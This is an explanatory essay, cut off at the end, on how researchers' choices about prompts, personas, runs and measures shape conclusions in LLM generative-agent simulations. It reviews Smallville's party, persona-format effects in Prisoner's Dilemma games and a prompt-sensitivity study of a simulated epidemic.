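# How researchers' choices and selected anecdotes shape the conclusions of generative-agent studies

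## What a generative-agent study is and where its authors make choices

A generative-agent study is a computer simulation in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes the words and actions of a group of characters. Researchers put the characters in a town, a market, a game or a social network, let them interact, and report what the group did. Each character is a generative agent, whose behavior the model generates from a description of the character, a record of past events and an account of the current situation. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 characters.

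Social scientists simulated societies long before generative agents. In a conventional agent-based model, the researcher writes each rule of behavior, and a critic can read the rules and change them. In their review of the field, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) point out that with a language model, much of the behavior comes from the model's internal parameters, which nobody can read the way they read written rules. The researcher still shapes the result, but through prompts, settings and surroundings whose effects are hard to foresee.

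### How one agent works

Designs differ, but most follow a loop like the one Park and colleagues described. For example, an imaginary agent called Ines might run a bakery in a village where the well is drying up.

1. The program that runs the village sends Ines's agent a line of text about whatever is nearby, such as "Tomas is filling four buckets at the well."
2. The program stores that line, with the time, in a running list of everything the agent has observed.
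3. The list soon grows too long to show to the model in full, so the program picks out the entries that score highest for being recent, important and relevant to the moment. Researchers call this step retrieval.
4. The model reads Ines's description and a summary of her recent days and writes a plan for today, first in broad strokes, then by the hour, then in stretches of five to fifteen minutes.
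5. At each tick of the clock the model gets the newest observation and decides whether Ines should keep to her plan or react. It returns a sentence ("Ines walks to the well"), and the program updates the village to match.
6. If Ines meets someone, the model writes her next line of dialogue from what her memory holds about that person and from the conversation so far.

The program adds plans and conversations back to the list, and the loop starts again. From time to time, the model also draws a general conclusion from recent entries, for instance that Tomas takes more than his share, and the program stores that as a memory too. The loop includes a planning step because when Park and colleagues asked the model only for the next action, one character had lunch at noon, at half past twelve and at one.

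Words like "remember" and "decide" are shorthand here, as Park and colleagues say in a footnote. According to Taillandier and colleagues, most of these simulations use a model whose parameters stay fixed throughout. Anything an agent has "learned" by day three is text that the program saved and later retrieved for the model.

### What changes when agents share a world

When twenty agents share the village, each one's output becomes part of the others' input. If Ines complains about Tomas to a customer, the program stores the complaint in the customer's memory, and the next day it may appear in the prompt that produces the customer's behavior. The agents also share physical facts, such as the water level in the well. As a result, the group can form patterns that no single prompt describes, and most such studies are designed to find these patterns.

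The twenty villagers usually all run on the same model and differ only in their descriptions, memories and situations. Smallville used one model, and Project Sid, a later simulation inside the video game Minecraft, used a single vendor. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform that can mix models from different companies, reports that mixed populations remain rare.

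When twenty copies of a model settle on a rule, their agreement is harder to interpret than agreement among twenty people, because the rule may simply be the answer that the model tends to give. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, lists this problem among six recurring threats to validity. Giving each copy a different persona (its written description) helps, but Taillandier and colleagues cite evidence that models drift back toward generic, socially acceptable behavior even when the personas are distinct.

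### One imaginary study, from question to headline

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a village without a leader will agree on a rule for sharing scarce water.

The team first tries two models and keeps the one whose characters talk more, since a silent village would be useless. It then writes twenty personas and makes most of the characters old neighbors, which seems natural for a village, though it could have made them strangers or given two families a feud. In a trial run the characters ignore the well, so the team adds a sentence to every prompt asking each character to consider how its actions affect the village. The team also sets the characters' memory to favor recent events, so last night's talk about water shows up in nearly every prompt the next morning.

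The team also has to set the environment's rules. It builds a meeting hall because villages have them, and it doesn't program a way to steal water at night because that would take another week of work. It sets the length of the simulation at ten days. After a dozen short trials, it has money for one full run.

On day six Ines gives a speech at the well, and several neighbors agree to take two buckets each. As its measure, the team counts the villagers who mention the two-bucket rule when asked, and finds fourteen out of twenty. It could have counted the buckets each household drew instead, which might have led to a different conclusion. The paper opens with the speech, and the headline reads "AI villagers invent water rationing."

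The team chose a model, personas, a prompt, memory settings, an environment, a length for the simulation, a number of runs, a measure and an episode to recount. Nobody cheated, and each choice had a decent reason, but a careful colleague could have chosen differently every time. Readers see one of 512 possible versions of the study, even if each of these nine choices had only two reasonable options.

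### Degrees of freedom and forking paths

Psychologists met this problem before language models existed. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions a scientist makes while collecting and analyzing data, such as when to stop, what to exclude and which measure to use. They simulated experiments on pure noise, where a standard test should find a false effect 5% of the time. A researcher who exploited four common kinds of flexibility and reported whichever analysis gave a significant result would find one 61% of the time. They blamed ambiguity and the wish for a result, not bad intent. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that the problem can arise even when the researcher runs only one analysis. Write the data as *y* and the analytic choices as φ. If the researcher fixed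 φ in advance, the test is *T(y; φ)* and its stated error rate is correct. If the data helped to suggest the choices, the test is *T(y; φ(y))*, and other data would have led to a different test that looked just as reasonable. The imaginary team is in this position, because if the villagers had come to blows at the well, the same ten-day study would have produced a paper about conflict.

The 61% figure applies to small two-group experiments with significance tests. It does not apply to simulated villages, because a story about one run has no error rate to inflate. But the reasoning behind the figure applies even more strongly to generative-agent studies, because of three of their features.

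### Why the problem takes a special form here

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) catalogs the choices researchers make in such experiments, from the model version and memory settings to how they handle refusals and which trials they leave unreported. To show how these choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested whether models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let a first number pull a later estimate toward it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have picked a defensible version and reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or an effect in the opposite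 direction. Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about anchoring. The experiment also used single estimates with no shared world, so a simulated village would involve further choices.

Short runs are also cheap. According to Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, one experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Researchers can vary the design of studies on people too, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions they can try. Standard machine-learning benchmarks cost little to rerun, but their test questions are fixed. With agents, researchers can change the design freely and rerun it at little cost, and the attempts they discard don't appear in the published paper.

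The third feature is feedback. An odd remark in a simulated village enters another agent's memory and can change what happens for the rest of the run, whereas an odd answer in a survey doesn't affect the other answers. Taillandier and colleagues propose a way to describe this. Let ε be the size of a small disturbance, such as the share of corrupted memories, and let *E(T; ε)* be the difference it has made to the whole group by time *T*. If *E* grows in proportion to ε, errors merely add up. If it grows like ε raised to a power greater than one, or keeps growing exponentially over time, the interactions amplify the disturbance. The agents may also slide toward the model's default behavior wherever they started, in which case repeated runs would agree with one another while sharing the same bias. Taillandier and colleagues propose these cases for future tests and did not measure how often each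 occurs. Park and colleagues took the problem into account when they compared versions of their architecture. They did not rerun the town for each version, because the runs would have drifted into different states and been difficult to compare.

Only small experiments are cheap. Simulating two days in Smallville took several real days and thousands of dollars in model fees. Prices have changed since 2023, but studies have also become more ambitious, and Taillandier and colleagues still describe a trade-off between rich agents and the number of runs a team can afford. Akkil and colleagues ran five simulated worlds for 15 real days, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. The outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population. Because each population had only one world, it is hard to know how much of that contrast comes from the models and how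 much would have appeared between two runs of the same model.

The combination of cheap trials and expensive long runs is probably worse than either would be alone. A team can adjust its prompts over dozens of quick trials until the village behaves interestingly, and then pay for a single long run. The team then writes up the long run, although it did its searching in the trials.

### Three kinds of claim

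How much these choices matter depends on what the study claims. For example, "AI villagers invent water rationing" could be a claim about people, language-model agents, or the software the team built.

If it is read as a claim about people, it means that human villagers in a drought would tend to do the same, and only evidence from people can support that. Tranchero, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues (2024), in *Theorizing with Large Language Models*, defend using simulation to study people and are clear about its limits. They reran an experiment in which groups search for valuable projects and earn less if someone tells them in advance where a middling one lies. Their agents showed the same pattern as the human participants. They then changed the game and found that larger groups of agents crowded onto the middling project, and that the crowding stopped once agents had to split the reward. They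 treat these extensions as ideas to test on people or with observational data. That seems right, because an easy way to find hypotheses is useful even if it cannot confirm them. Many studies lack human data for comparison. Among those that *The PIMMUR Principles* could score on this point, 36.1% used data from real societies as their reference where such a comparison was called for. Even a good match with human data leaves doubt, because quite different individual behavior can produce the same group pattern.

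A study's main claim might instead be about the agents themselves. Vaccaro notes that their behavior has become a subject in its own right now that companies use agents to negotiate and make decisions. Akkil and colleagues make a claim of this kind when they report that agents behaved differently in mixed groups than among copies of themselves. Testing such a claim means checking whether the behavior recurs in new runs, with reworded prompts and in other models, and whether the instructions asked for it. It doesn't require human data. A result from one version of one model supports a claim about that version only.

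Or the team may only mean that its architecture, the arrangement of memory, planning and prompts around the model, can produce a village that organizes itself. This is the most modest reading and the easiest to support, because one successful run is enough to show that something is possible. To find out which part of the architecture is responsible, researchers use ablation, which means removing a component and seeing whether the result goes away. Park and colleagues did this by cutting off access to different kinds of memory and asking 100 people to rank the agents' interview answers by how believable they were. Believability suited their goal of creating convincing characters for games and other interactive software, but it wouldn't show a team what real villagers do when the well runs dry.

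## Tracing a headline back to its inputs: the Valentine's Day party in Smallville

The best-known event in Smallville is a Valentine's Day party. Isabella Rodriguez, who runs Hobbs Cafe, spent two simulated days inviting other characters. Her friend Maria helped her decorate and asked Klaus, a student she had a crush on, to come along. At 5 p.m. on February 14, five guests turned up. The characters did not think up the party themselves. Some retellings say they did, but Park and colleagues never wrote that.

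The party is good practice for the first job of anyone reading such a study, which is to list what the researchers put in, what they ran and what they measured. Most of the answers are in the paper, and some are in the code. These questions cover most studies:

- What text did the researchers write into each agent before the run, word for word, and did some agents get something that others didn't?
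- What did the environment supply, such as meeting places, opening hours or a rule about who can talk to whom?
- Which model did they use, and how does it tend to behave whatever the prompt?
- How many full runs did they make, how long did each last, and did anyone step in?
- Does each episode in the paper come from those runs or from a demonstration?
- What did they count, when did they count it, and who decided what qualified?
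- What would the count have been on an uneventful day?

Park and colleagues ran Smallville on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, because only invited developers could use GPT-4 at the time. The numbers below are a poor guide to what agents do today, but the method behind them is still typical of the field.

### What the authors put in

In their abstract, Park and colleagues describe the starting point as "only a single user-specified notion", that one agent wants to throw a party. In the body of the paper, they list two things they set for this scenario: Isabella's wish to hold the party and Maria's crush on Klaus. Both are starting intentions, which are goals or facts that researchers write into an agent before the run.

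The crush matters because the abstract lists dates among the results, and the only date the paper describes is between Maria and Klaus. The model still had to generate Maria's invitation and Klaus's acceptance, but the authors supplied the motive. Maria and Klaus were also two of the party's five guests.

Isabella's starting intention included the party's place, date and hours, from 5 to 7 p.m. Park and colleagues write that the agents coordinated to show up at the right time, but the researchers had supplied that time themselves. The agents still had to pass the details on, remember them and act on them a day later. The researchers also gave another resident, Sam Moore, a starting intention, which was that he was running for mayor.

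The authors also wrote a paragraph about each of the 25 characters, and the program stored every statement in it as a memory. The paragraph for John Lin, who works at the pharmacy, has ten statements, including that John thinks Sam Moore is a kind and nice man and that John and his colleague Tom Moreno like to discuss local politics. Later in the paper, the authors illustrate how news spreads with a conversation between John and Tom about Sam's chances of becoming mayor. A description is supposed to shape what a character talks about, so this isn't improper. But a reader who saw only the conversation might credit the agents with an interest in politics that the authors had given them.

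The exact wording of Isabella's starting intention matters even more, and Park and colleagues paraphrase it in the paper instead of printing it. If the text was only that Isabella wants to hold a party, then the model came up with the idea of inviting people. If the text was that she is planning a party and telling everyone about it, then the inviting followed a leading instruction, a sentence that tells an agent to show the behavior under study, and all the agents did on their own was deliver the message and turn up. Park and colleagues list spreading the word among the behaviors that their architecture initiated, so this part of their claim depends on a line or two of text. Anyone who wants to repeat the claim should first read Isabella's starting file in the released code.

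A starting intention can also influence an agent more than an ordinary memory does. The program puts a summary of the character into the prompts for planning, reacting and talking, and rebuilds it at intervals from memories about the character's traits, occupation and recent progress. *Hands-on LLM-based Agents* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on the system of Park and colleagues, prints a description of Isabella for the day of the party. The field for her current state opens with "Today is the day!" and ends with her confidence that the party will be a great success. That text goes into the prompt for her daily plan, and in the plan she reviews the final details of the party at seven in the morning. An agent with such a description is unlikely to forget her own party, but her guests depended on whatever the program retrieved for them, which may be one reason so many stayed away.

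The town and the model were also inputs. Park and colleagues drew the map and gave each agent a set of places it already knew. Many agents chose the cafe for lunch, so Isabella would have met people there anyway while she worked. The model's makers had trained it to follow instructions, and Park and colleagues suspect that this made the agents too polite and cooperative. Other characters suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to the party, and Isabella rarely said no, although these ideas didn't fit her interests. When someone later asked whether she liked English literature, she replied that she was very interested in it. If a model rarely produces refusals, invitations and offers of help will go smoothly whoever the characters are.

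### What they ran

Park and colleagues report the party from a single run of two game days. That is understandable given the cost, but one run can't show whether five guests was a typical turnout. *Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reran the party three times with modified code and a newer model, and eight, six and eight guests came.

In some of the paper's episodes, a user intervened. Smallville lets a user speak to a character as its "inner voice", which makes the character more likely to treat the message as an order. When a user told John Lin this way that he was going to run against Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son. A user can also set Isabella's stove to "burning", and she will turn it off and make her breakfast again. The paper openly presents these episodes as demonstrations of the controls, and states that news of the party and Sam's candidacy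 spread without user intervention. But someone who skims it for anecdotes could easily mistake a demonstration for unprompted behavior and report John's candidacy as a sign of political ambition among the agents.

### What they measured

Park and colleagues looked for three outcomes they call emergent, meaning that nobody programmed them in: the spread of information, new relationships and coordination. The table shows their results for each, alongside the relevant inputs.

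| Outcome | What the authors put in | Start | End | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who knew about the party | Isabella's intention, with time and place | 1 | 13 | A "yes" in an interview, with a matching conversation in memory |
| Agents who knew about Sam's candidacy | Sam's intention to run | 1 | 8 | The same |
| Network density | Acquaintances named in the descriptions | 0.167 | 0.74 | Pairs of agents who each knew of the other |
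| Guests at the party | Isabella's intention and Maria's crush | none | 5 of 12 | Showing up at the cafe after hearing about the party |

Network density is the share of all possible pairs that are connected. For *V* agents and *E* connected pairs, it equals 2*E* / (*V*(*V* − 1)). Twenty-five agents make 300 possible pairs, so the rise in density means that the number of connected pairs grew from about 50 to about 222. The authors call this relationship formation, which is a generous term. A pair counted as connected if both agents said they knew of each other, so two characters who had introduced themselves once in the park could qualify. The increase is good evidence that the agents met widely and that the program kept a usable record of the meetings, but not that they formed 172 new friendships.

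The interview answers are more trustworthy than a language model's answers usually are, because the researchers checked them. For every agent that claimed to know about the party or the candidacy, they found a conversation in which it had heard the news. They ran the same check on answers about other agents and found that 6 out of 453 were invented.

However, this check catches only false "yes" answers. Retrieval sometimes failed, so an agent could deny knowing something that was in its memory. In one interview, Rajiv Patel said he hadn't been following the election closely, even though he had heard that Sam was running. Tom knew he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but he wasn't sure there was a party. If agents made the same mistake in the interviews used for the table, the true figures are higher than 13 and 8. The count also doesn't measure whether agents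 had the details right. Isabella correctly said that Sam was a candidate, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed.

Attendance is firmer evidence because it depends on where the agents went, not on what they said. Besides Isabella, twelve agents had heard about the party, and seven of them didn't come. In interviews with the researchers, three of the seven named a conflict. Rajiv, for example, was busy with an upcoming show. The other four expressed interest but had made no plan to go that day.

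The fact that some invited agents stayed away strengthens the study in one respect, because all twelve should have come if the model simply acted out anything that sounded like a suggestion. The reasons the agents gave for not coming are weaker evidence, since the model composed them during the interview from whatever memories the program retrieved. Their stored plans for that afternoon would be a better place to look for an explanation.

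*Generative Agents* doesn't report how many agents visit the cafe on an ordinary evening, which readers need to know to judge how unusual five guests are. In one of the reruns by Choi and colleagues, two agents visited the cafe during the party's original hours even though Isabella had postponed it.

### What the ablation tested

Park and colleagues' ablation did not test which parts of the architecture the party needed.

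The researchers interviewed agents at the end of a two-day run with the full architecture, asking about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises and their views of other characters. Four versions of the program answered each question. The first had access to everything in the agent's memory, the second had no access to reflections (the general conclusions stored there), the third had no access to reflections or plans, and the fourth had no access to any stored memory. For comparison, the researchers paid a crowdworker for each agent to watch a replay of its two days and answer in its voice. A hundred evaluators then each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked the five answers to each of five questions from most to least believable.

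To turn the rankings into scores, the authors used TrueSkill, a rating system that Xbox Live uses for players of online games.

| Who answered | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without any stored memory | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. If the authors kept TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings imply that the full version would win about 69% of comparisons with the version that lacked only reflections and about 93% with the version without memory.

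*Generative Agents* also reports that the full version beat the one without memory by eight standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures the uncertainty in a TrueSkill rating, and it shrinks as more rankings come in. Effect sizes in psychology usually rest on how much individual people or answers vary, so a reader shouldn't compare this figure with those.

The order of removal limits what the ablation can show about single components. The study removed reflections first, then plans as well, then everything. No version lacked only plans, so the drop from 26.88 to 25.64 shows only what plans add to an agent without reflections. Plans may add more or less to an agent that has reflections.

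For the party, the main limitation is that every version answered from the same memories, which came from a run in which the agents had planned and reflected the whole time. The version without plans only had to answer questions afterwards without looking at the plans, and never had to get through two days without planning. Park and colleagues argue that this design probably understates the differences, since a weaker agent would also have had worse days to remember. That is a reasonable argument about believability, and in the abstract they claim only that each component contributes to believability.

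The ablation therefore supports the claim that memory, plans and reflections make an agent's answers more believable, but it can't show which of them the party depended on. To find out, someone would have to switch off one component, run the whole town, count the guests, and repeat this often enough to rule out chance. Planning probably matters, because a guest has to be in a particular place at a particular hour. Reflection might not matter, because an agent may not need general conclusions about its own life to remember an invitation and walk to a cafe.

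### What the authors disclosed

Much of this criticism uses facts that Park and colleagues published themselves, including a detailed account of the agents' failures. Some agents went to the bar for lunch after they learned that it existed. Others entered shops after closing time, or walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom because they assumed it had room for several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do. Park and colleagues suggest calling it a "one-person bathroom" in the town's description, which also shows how a small change in wording might change what the agents do.

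"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" also qualifies its comparison with people. It presents the crowdworker baseline as a test of basic competence, not as the best that humans could do. It describes the robustness of generative agents as "still largely unknown" and recommends longer simulations with other models and settings. It also says that generative agents should never replace real human input in studies and design. Citing Smallville as proof of how human communities behave goes against these warnings.

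### How the story changed in retelling

Document Journal (2023), a culture magazine, reported that one agent "suggested they throw a Valentine's Day party" and that the bots then decided to send out invitations. The article leaves out the researchers and attributes the idea for the party to the agent. Someone watching the replay could easily make this mistake, because the first visible event is Isabella talking about her plans.

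*Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), does say that the researchers suggested the party to one character. That character invited friends and acquaintances, "many of whom" came at the correct time and place. In the paper, five of the twelve invited characters came. The article also mentions that one character asked another on a date, but leaves out the crush.

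In the same article, Joon Sung Park, the paper's first author, says, "We didn't design anything at a societal level." Whether that is right depends on what counts as design. Nobody wrote a rule that made the agents gather at the cafe, and in a conventional game a developer would have had to script dozens of characters to get the same scene. But the authors did decide which characters knew each other on the first morning, who was in love and what there was to talk about. The party was emergent if the word means only that no rule prescribed the gathering, but not if it means that the gathering arose from nothing in particular.

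A third retelling, *LLMs Get a Life*, a summary from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, says that the 100 evaluators put questions to the agents. They actually compared and ranked answers that the researchers had already collected. A ranking can show which of five answers is the most believable, but someone talking freely with the agent could still find all five unconvincing.

A headline could include the inputs and the count without becoming much longer: "Researchers gave a simulated cafe owner a plan for a party, and five of the twelve characters who heard about it came."

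## Wording prompts and personas, and testing whether the wording matters

In the imaginary village with the failing well, the team might describe Ines as someone who "is careful with water" or who "hates to waste water". Few people would see a difference, but suppose the model has her fill three buckets on the first morning under one description and two under the other. The program gives Tomas's agent a line stating how much she took, the agent uses it to work out how much Tomas should take, and his choice then reaches the next neighbor. By day six the two villages could have different rules about the well, or the same rule if the other villagers take two buckets whatever Ines does.

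A change of wording can therefore affect one agent a lot and the group hardly at all, or the other way round. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured both effects in a society of two players, the smallest possible.

### Measuring sensitivity

Pick an outcome *Y*, such as the share of moves in which players cooperate. Run the simulation many times with each wording, keep everything else the same, and subtract one average from the other:

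Δ = (mean of *Y* with the new wording) − (mean of *Y* with the old wording)

Ye and colleagues define the sensitivity *S* as the absolute value of Δ. If cooperation falls from 80% to 50%, Δ is −0.3 and *S* is 0.3.

To find out what interaction adds, they first had each model play against four simple programs that never read a persona. Always-Cooperate and Always-Defect do what their names suggest, Random flips a coin, and Tit-for-Tat starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move. The sensitivity against fixed opponents is the average over the four:

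*S*(fixed) = ¼ × (|Δ Always-Cooperate| + |Δ Always-Defect| + |Δ Random| + |Δ Tit-for-Tat|)

Suppose a new wording lowers cooperation by 50 percentage points against Always-Cooperate and 30 against Tit-for-Tat, raises it by 20 against Random, and changes nothing against Always-Defect. Then *S*(fixed) is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. Without the absolute values, the rise would cancel part of the fall, and the result would understate how much the wording changes cooperation.

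Next, two copies of the model play each other, both with the same wording, which gives *S*(LLM). The interaction gap is the difference:

*A* = *S*(LLM) − *S*(fixed)

A positive *A* means the wording matters more once agents respond to each other (Ye and colleagues call this amplification), and a negative *A* means it matters less (attenuation).

### One persona in three formats

The game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. Ye and colleagues made 30 runs per condition, paired by random seed, with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. If the program couldn't read a model's answer after one retry, it counted the move as a defection. Ye and colleagues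 don't report how often that happened.

Every player had the same strategic persona, in one of three formats. Here are the texts, line by line:

| Part | Prose | Bullets | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You are a strategic participant" | The heading "Persona profile" | The column headings "Persona" and "Value" |
| Aim | "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Same words as the bullet, labeled "Goal" |
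| Opponent | "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Same words, labeled "Observation focus" |
| Plan | "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Same words, labeled "Strategy" |
| Manner | "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Same words, labeled "Style" |

Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of their moves with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bulleted persona, a drop of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). The next table gives the change in cooperation between two agents for each pair of formats, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

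| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2* | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3* |

In the GPT-5.2 games, the average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round, about twice the fall in the cooperation rate. That is the expected ratio when both players switch to defection together, because each then gets 1 point instead of 3. If only one of them defected, the average payoff would fall only from 3 to 2.5. Assuming the averages pool both players, they imply that nearly three-quarters of the rounds with bullets ended in mutual defection and about a fifth in mutual cooperation. One player exploited the other in fewer than a tenth. This looks like retaliation, although averages can't show who defected first, or whether both did so from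 the first round.

### Do the three texts mean the same?

Ye and colleagues call the personas matched, but they don't report asking anyone to check. A critic could object that the bulleted persona ends with "Stay strategic and competitive" as an instruction on its own line, while the prose persona only describes the player as strategic and adds "while staying competitive" after the main instruction. A person who read the bulleted version's last line just before a game might well play harder.

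This objection has some force, but it can't explain all of the results. The bullets and the table contain the same four instructions word for word and differ only in layout and labels, yet cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents was 74 points higher with the table. The label "Style" might make an order to compete read like a remark about tone, but it seems unlikely to make most people switch from defecting to cooperating.

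Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the reverse pattern. Its agents cooperated about 36 points less with either the bullets or the table than with the prose, so the wording seems to have mattered for this model rather than the layout. If the study had compared only prose with bullets, it would have found a large drop in three models but missed that the reasons probably differ.

The bullets barely affected DeepSeek V3.2. A team that tested only this model would have concluded that persona format matters little.

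### When interaction amplifies the effect and when it shrinks it

GPT-5.2's sensitivity to the change from prose to bullets rose from 0.271 against fixed opponents to 0.752 between two agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more sensitive, but DeepSeek V3.2's sensitivity fell from 0.101 to 0.013. Results for the change from prose to table were less consistent.

| Model | Change | *S*(fixed) | *S*(LLM) | *A* |
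|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Prose to bullets | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prose to table | 0.589 | 0.012 | −0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose to bullets | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose to table | 0.429 | 0.143 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose to bullets | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose to table | 0.074 | 0.360 | +0.286 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prose to bullets | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.087 |
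| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prose to table | 0.055 | 0.077 | +0.022 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The GPT-5.2 row for prose and table is the strangest. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same experiment, helps to explain it. Against Always-Cooperate, agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the prose persona. Cooperating with such an opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the table agents must have defected, and the prose agents cooperated, in practically every round. Yet when two table agents met, they cooperated about 97% of the time. Someone who tested the persona only on single agents would have wrongly expected two of them to defect against each other.

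The prompts may be part of the explanation. When the opponent was a fixed program, the model read that its opponent followed an unknown external policy. When two agents played, each read that the other was also a model-driven player with the same prompt framing. An agent has good reason to cooperate if it expects its opponent to reason as it does, and good reason to look for weaknesses if it faces a fixed policy. *A* therefore measures the combined effect of interaction and the sentence describing the opponent. Rerunning the two-agent games without that sentence would separate the two effects.

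*A* also depends on which opponents the researchers pick. A sensible agent soon defects against Always-Defect whatever its persona, so including that program probably lowers *S*(fixed) and makes amplification look larger. I trust the direction of the big gaps more than their exact size.

The general point that single agents can't stand in for a group doesn't depend on these details. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove it in *Bias Cascade* with a toy example. Two players each pick 0 or 1 at random. In the next round, Player 1 repeats its own choice, which Player 2 can see. In one population, Player 2 always copies that choice, so the two match in that round. In the other, Player 2 always picks the opposite, so they don't. Each player in both populations still picks 0 and 1 equally often in every round, so a researcher who recorded only how often individuals picked each number couldn't tell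 the populations apart.

### Describing the game differently

Ye and colleagues also kept the prose persona and changed the description of the game. One version used the standard terms, a moralized version offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain, and a third described the choice in terms of risk.

In three of the four models, changing the description had a smaller effect than changing the persona's format. The exception was DeepSeek V3.2, where the largest difference between descriptions was 8.8 points, compared with 7.7 points between persona formats. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 points more with the moralized description than with the standard one. The largest difference between any two descriptions was 3.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Gemini difference was not statistically significant.

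Unlike the persona formats, the descriptions differ in meaning. People behave differently when someone describes a choice as exploitation, so a simulation of people arguably should react to the moralized version. The risk version would mislead an agent that believed it, because it presents cooperation as safer than defection. Under these payoffs, a defector always gets at least 1 point, but a cooperator can get nothing.

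Baseline cooperation also differed between the two experiments. Cooperation can't exceed 100%, so if the moralized description raised it by 19.3 points, the standard description produced at most 80.7%. In the persona experiment, the same model with the same prose persona cooperated 98.2% of the time, at least 17 points more. The two experiments' printed game descriptions differ in wording, and only one adds that the goal is to maximize total points, which may explain the gap. Either description would pass as an ordinary way to explain a Prisoner's Dilemma.

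### An epidemic that survived some rewording

Not every change of wording has such effects. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) tested a simulated epidemic in the town of Dewberry Hollow. Each of its 100 agents gets a daily prompt with its name, age, personality traits, symptoms and the share of the town that caught the virus the day before. The model then outputs whether the agent should stay at home. Agents that go out meet five others and may infect them.

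The researchers made five runs of up to 50 days for each version of the prompt, and compared each version with the original:

| Change | Average effect on the share of agents going out |
|---|---|
| "knows about" the virus became "is aware of" | −1.5 points, not significant |
| "knows" became "learns" | −10 points |
| Working to support oneself became working despite having enough savings | +9 points |
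| Only female names | 0 points, not significant |
| Every agent named Jose or Maria | −2 points, not significant |

These estimates come from a regression that compares days with similar case numbers. Where *c* is the share of new cases and *E* is 1 for the changed prompt and 0 for the original, it has the form:

share going out = β₀ + β₁*c* + β₂*c*² + β₃*E* + β₄*cE*

The table gives β₃ from a version without the last term. With that term included, the estimates for "learns" imply that on a day when 1% of the town fell ill, about 59% of people went out instead of 68%.

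Williams and Hosseinichimeh correctly predicted the effect of "learns", reasoning that someone who has just heard of a virus will be more careful. They also expected the line about savings to keep agents at home, but agents with savings went out more. They suggest that the model treated someone who works without needing the money as someone who enjoys going to work. That is a reasonable reading of the line, and it shows how easily a researcher can write something they didn't mean.

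Each comparison uses between 316 and 383 daily observations, but these come from only about ten runs, and days within a run are not independent, so the significant effects may be less certain than they look. Five runs per version are also too few to show that "is aware of" makes no difference, only that any difference was too small to detect. The authors point out that they tried only one pair of very close synonyms, and that more distant ones might still matter.

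The measure also leaves out part of the feedback. The regression compares days with similar case numbers, so it shows how agents respond to a given level of infection, not how many people fall ill by the end. In an epidemic, feedback probably dampens the effect of a change in wording. If a prompt makes agents go out more, cases rise, the newspaper reports it, and more agents stay at home. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one defection tends to provoke another, so feedback can amplify the effect. A team can often work out in advance which kind of feedback its simulation has, and should worry more about wording if behavior tends to reinforce itself.

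### Which model the epidemic result is about

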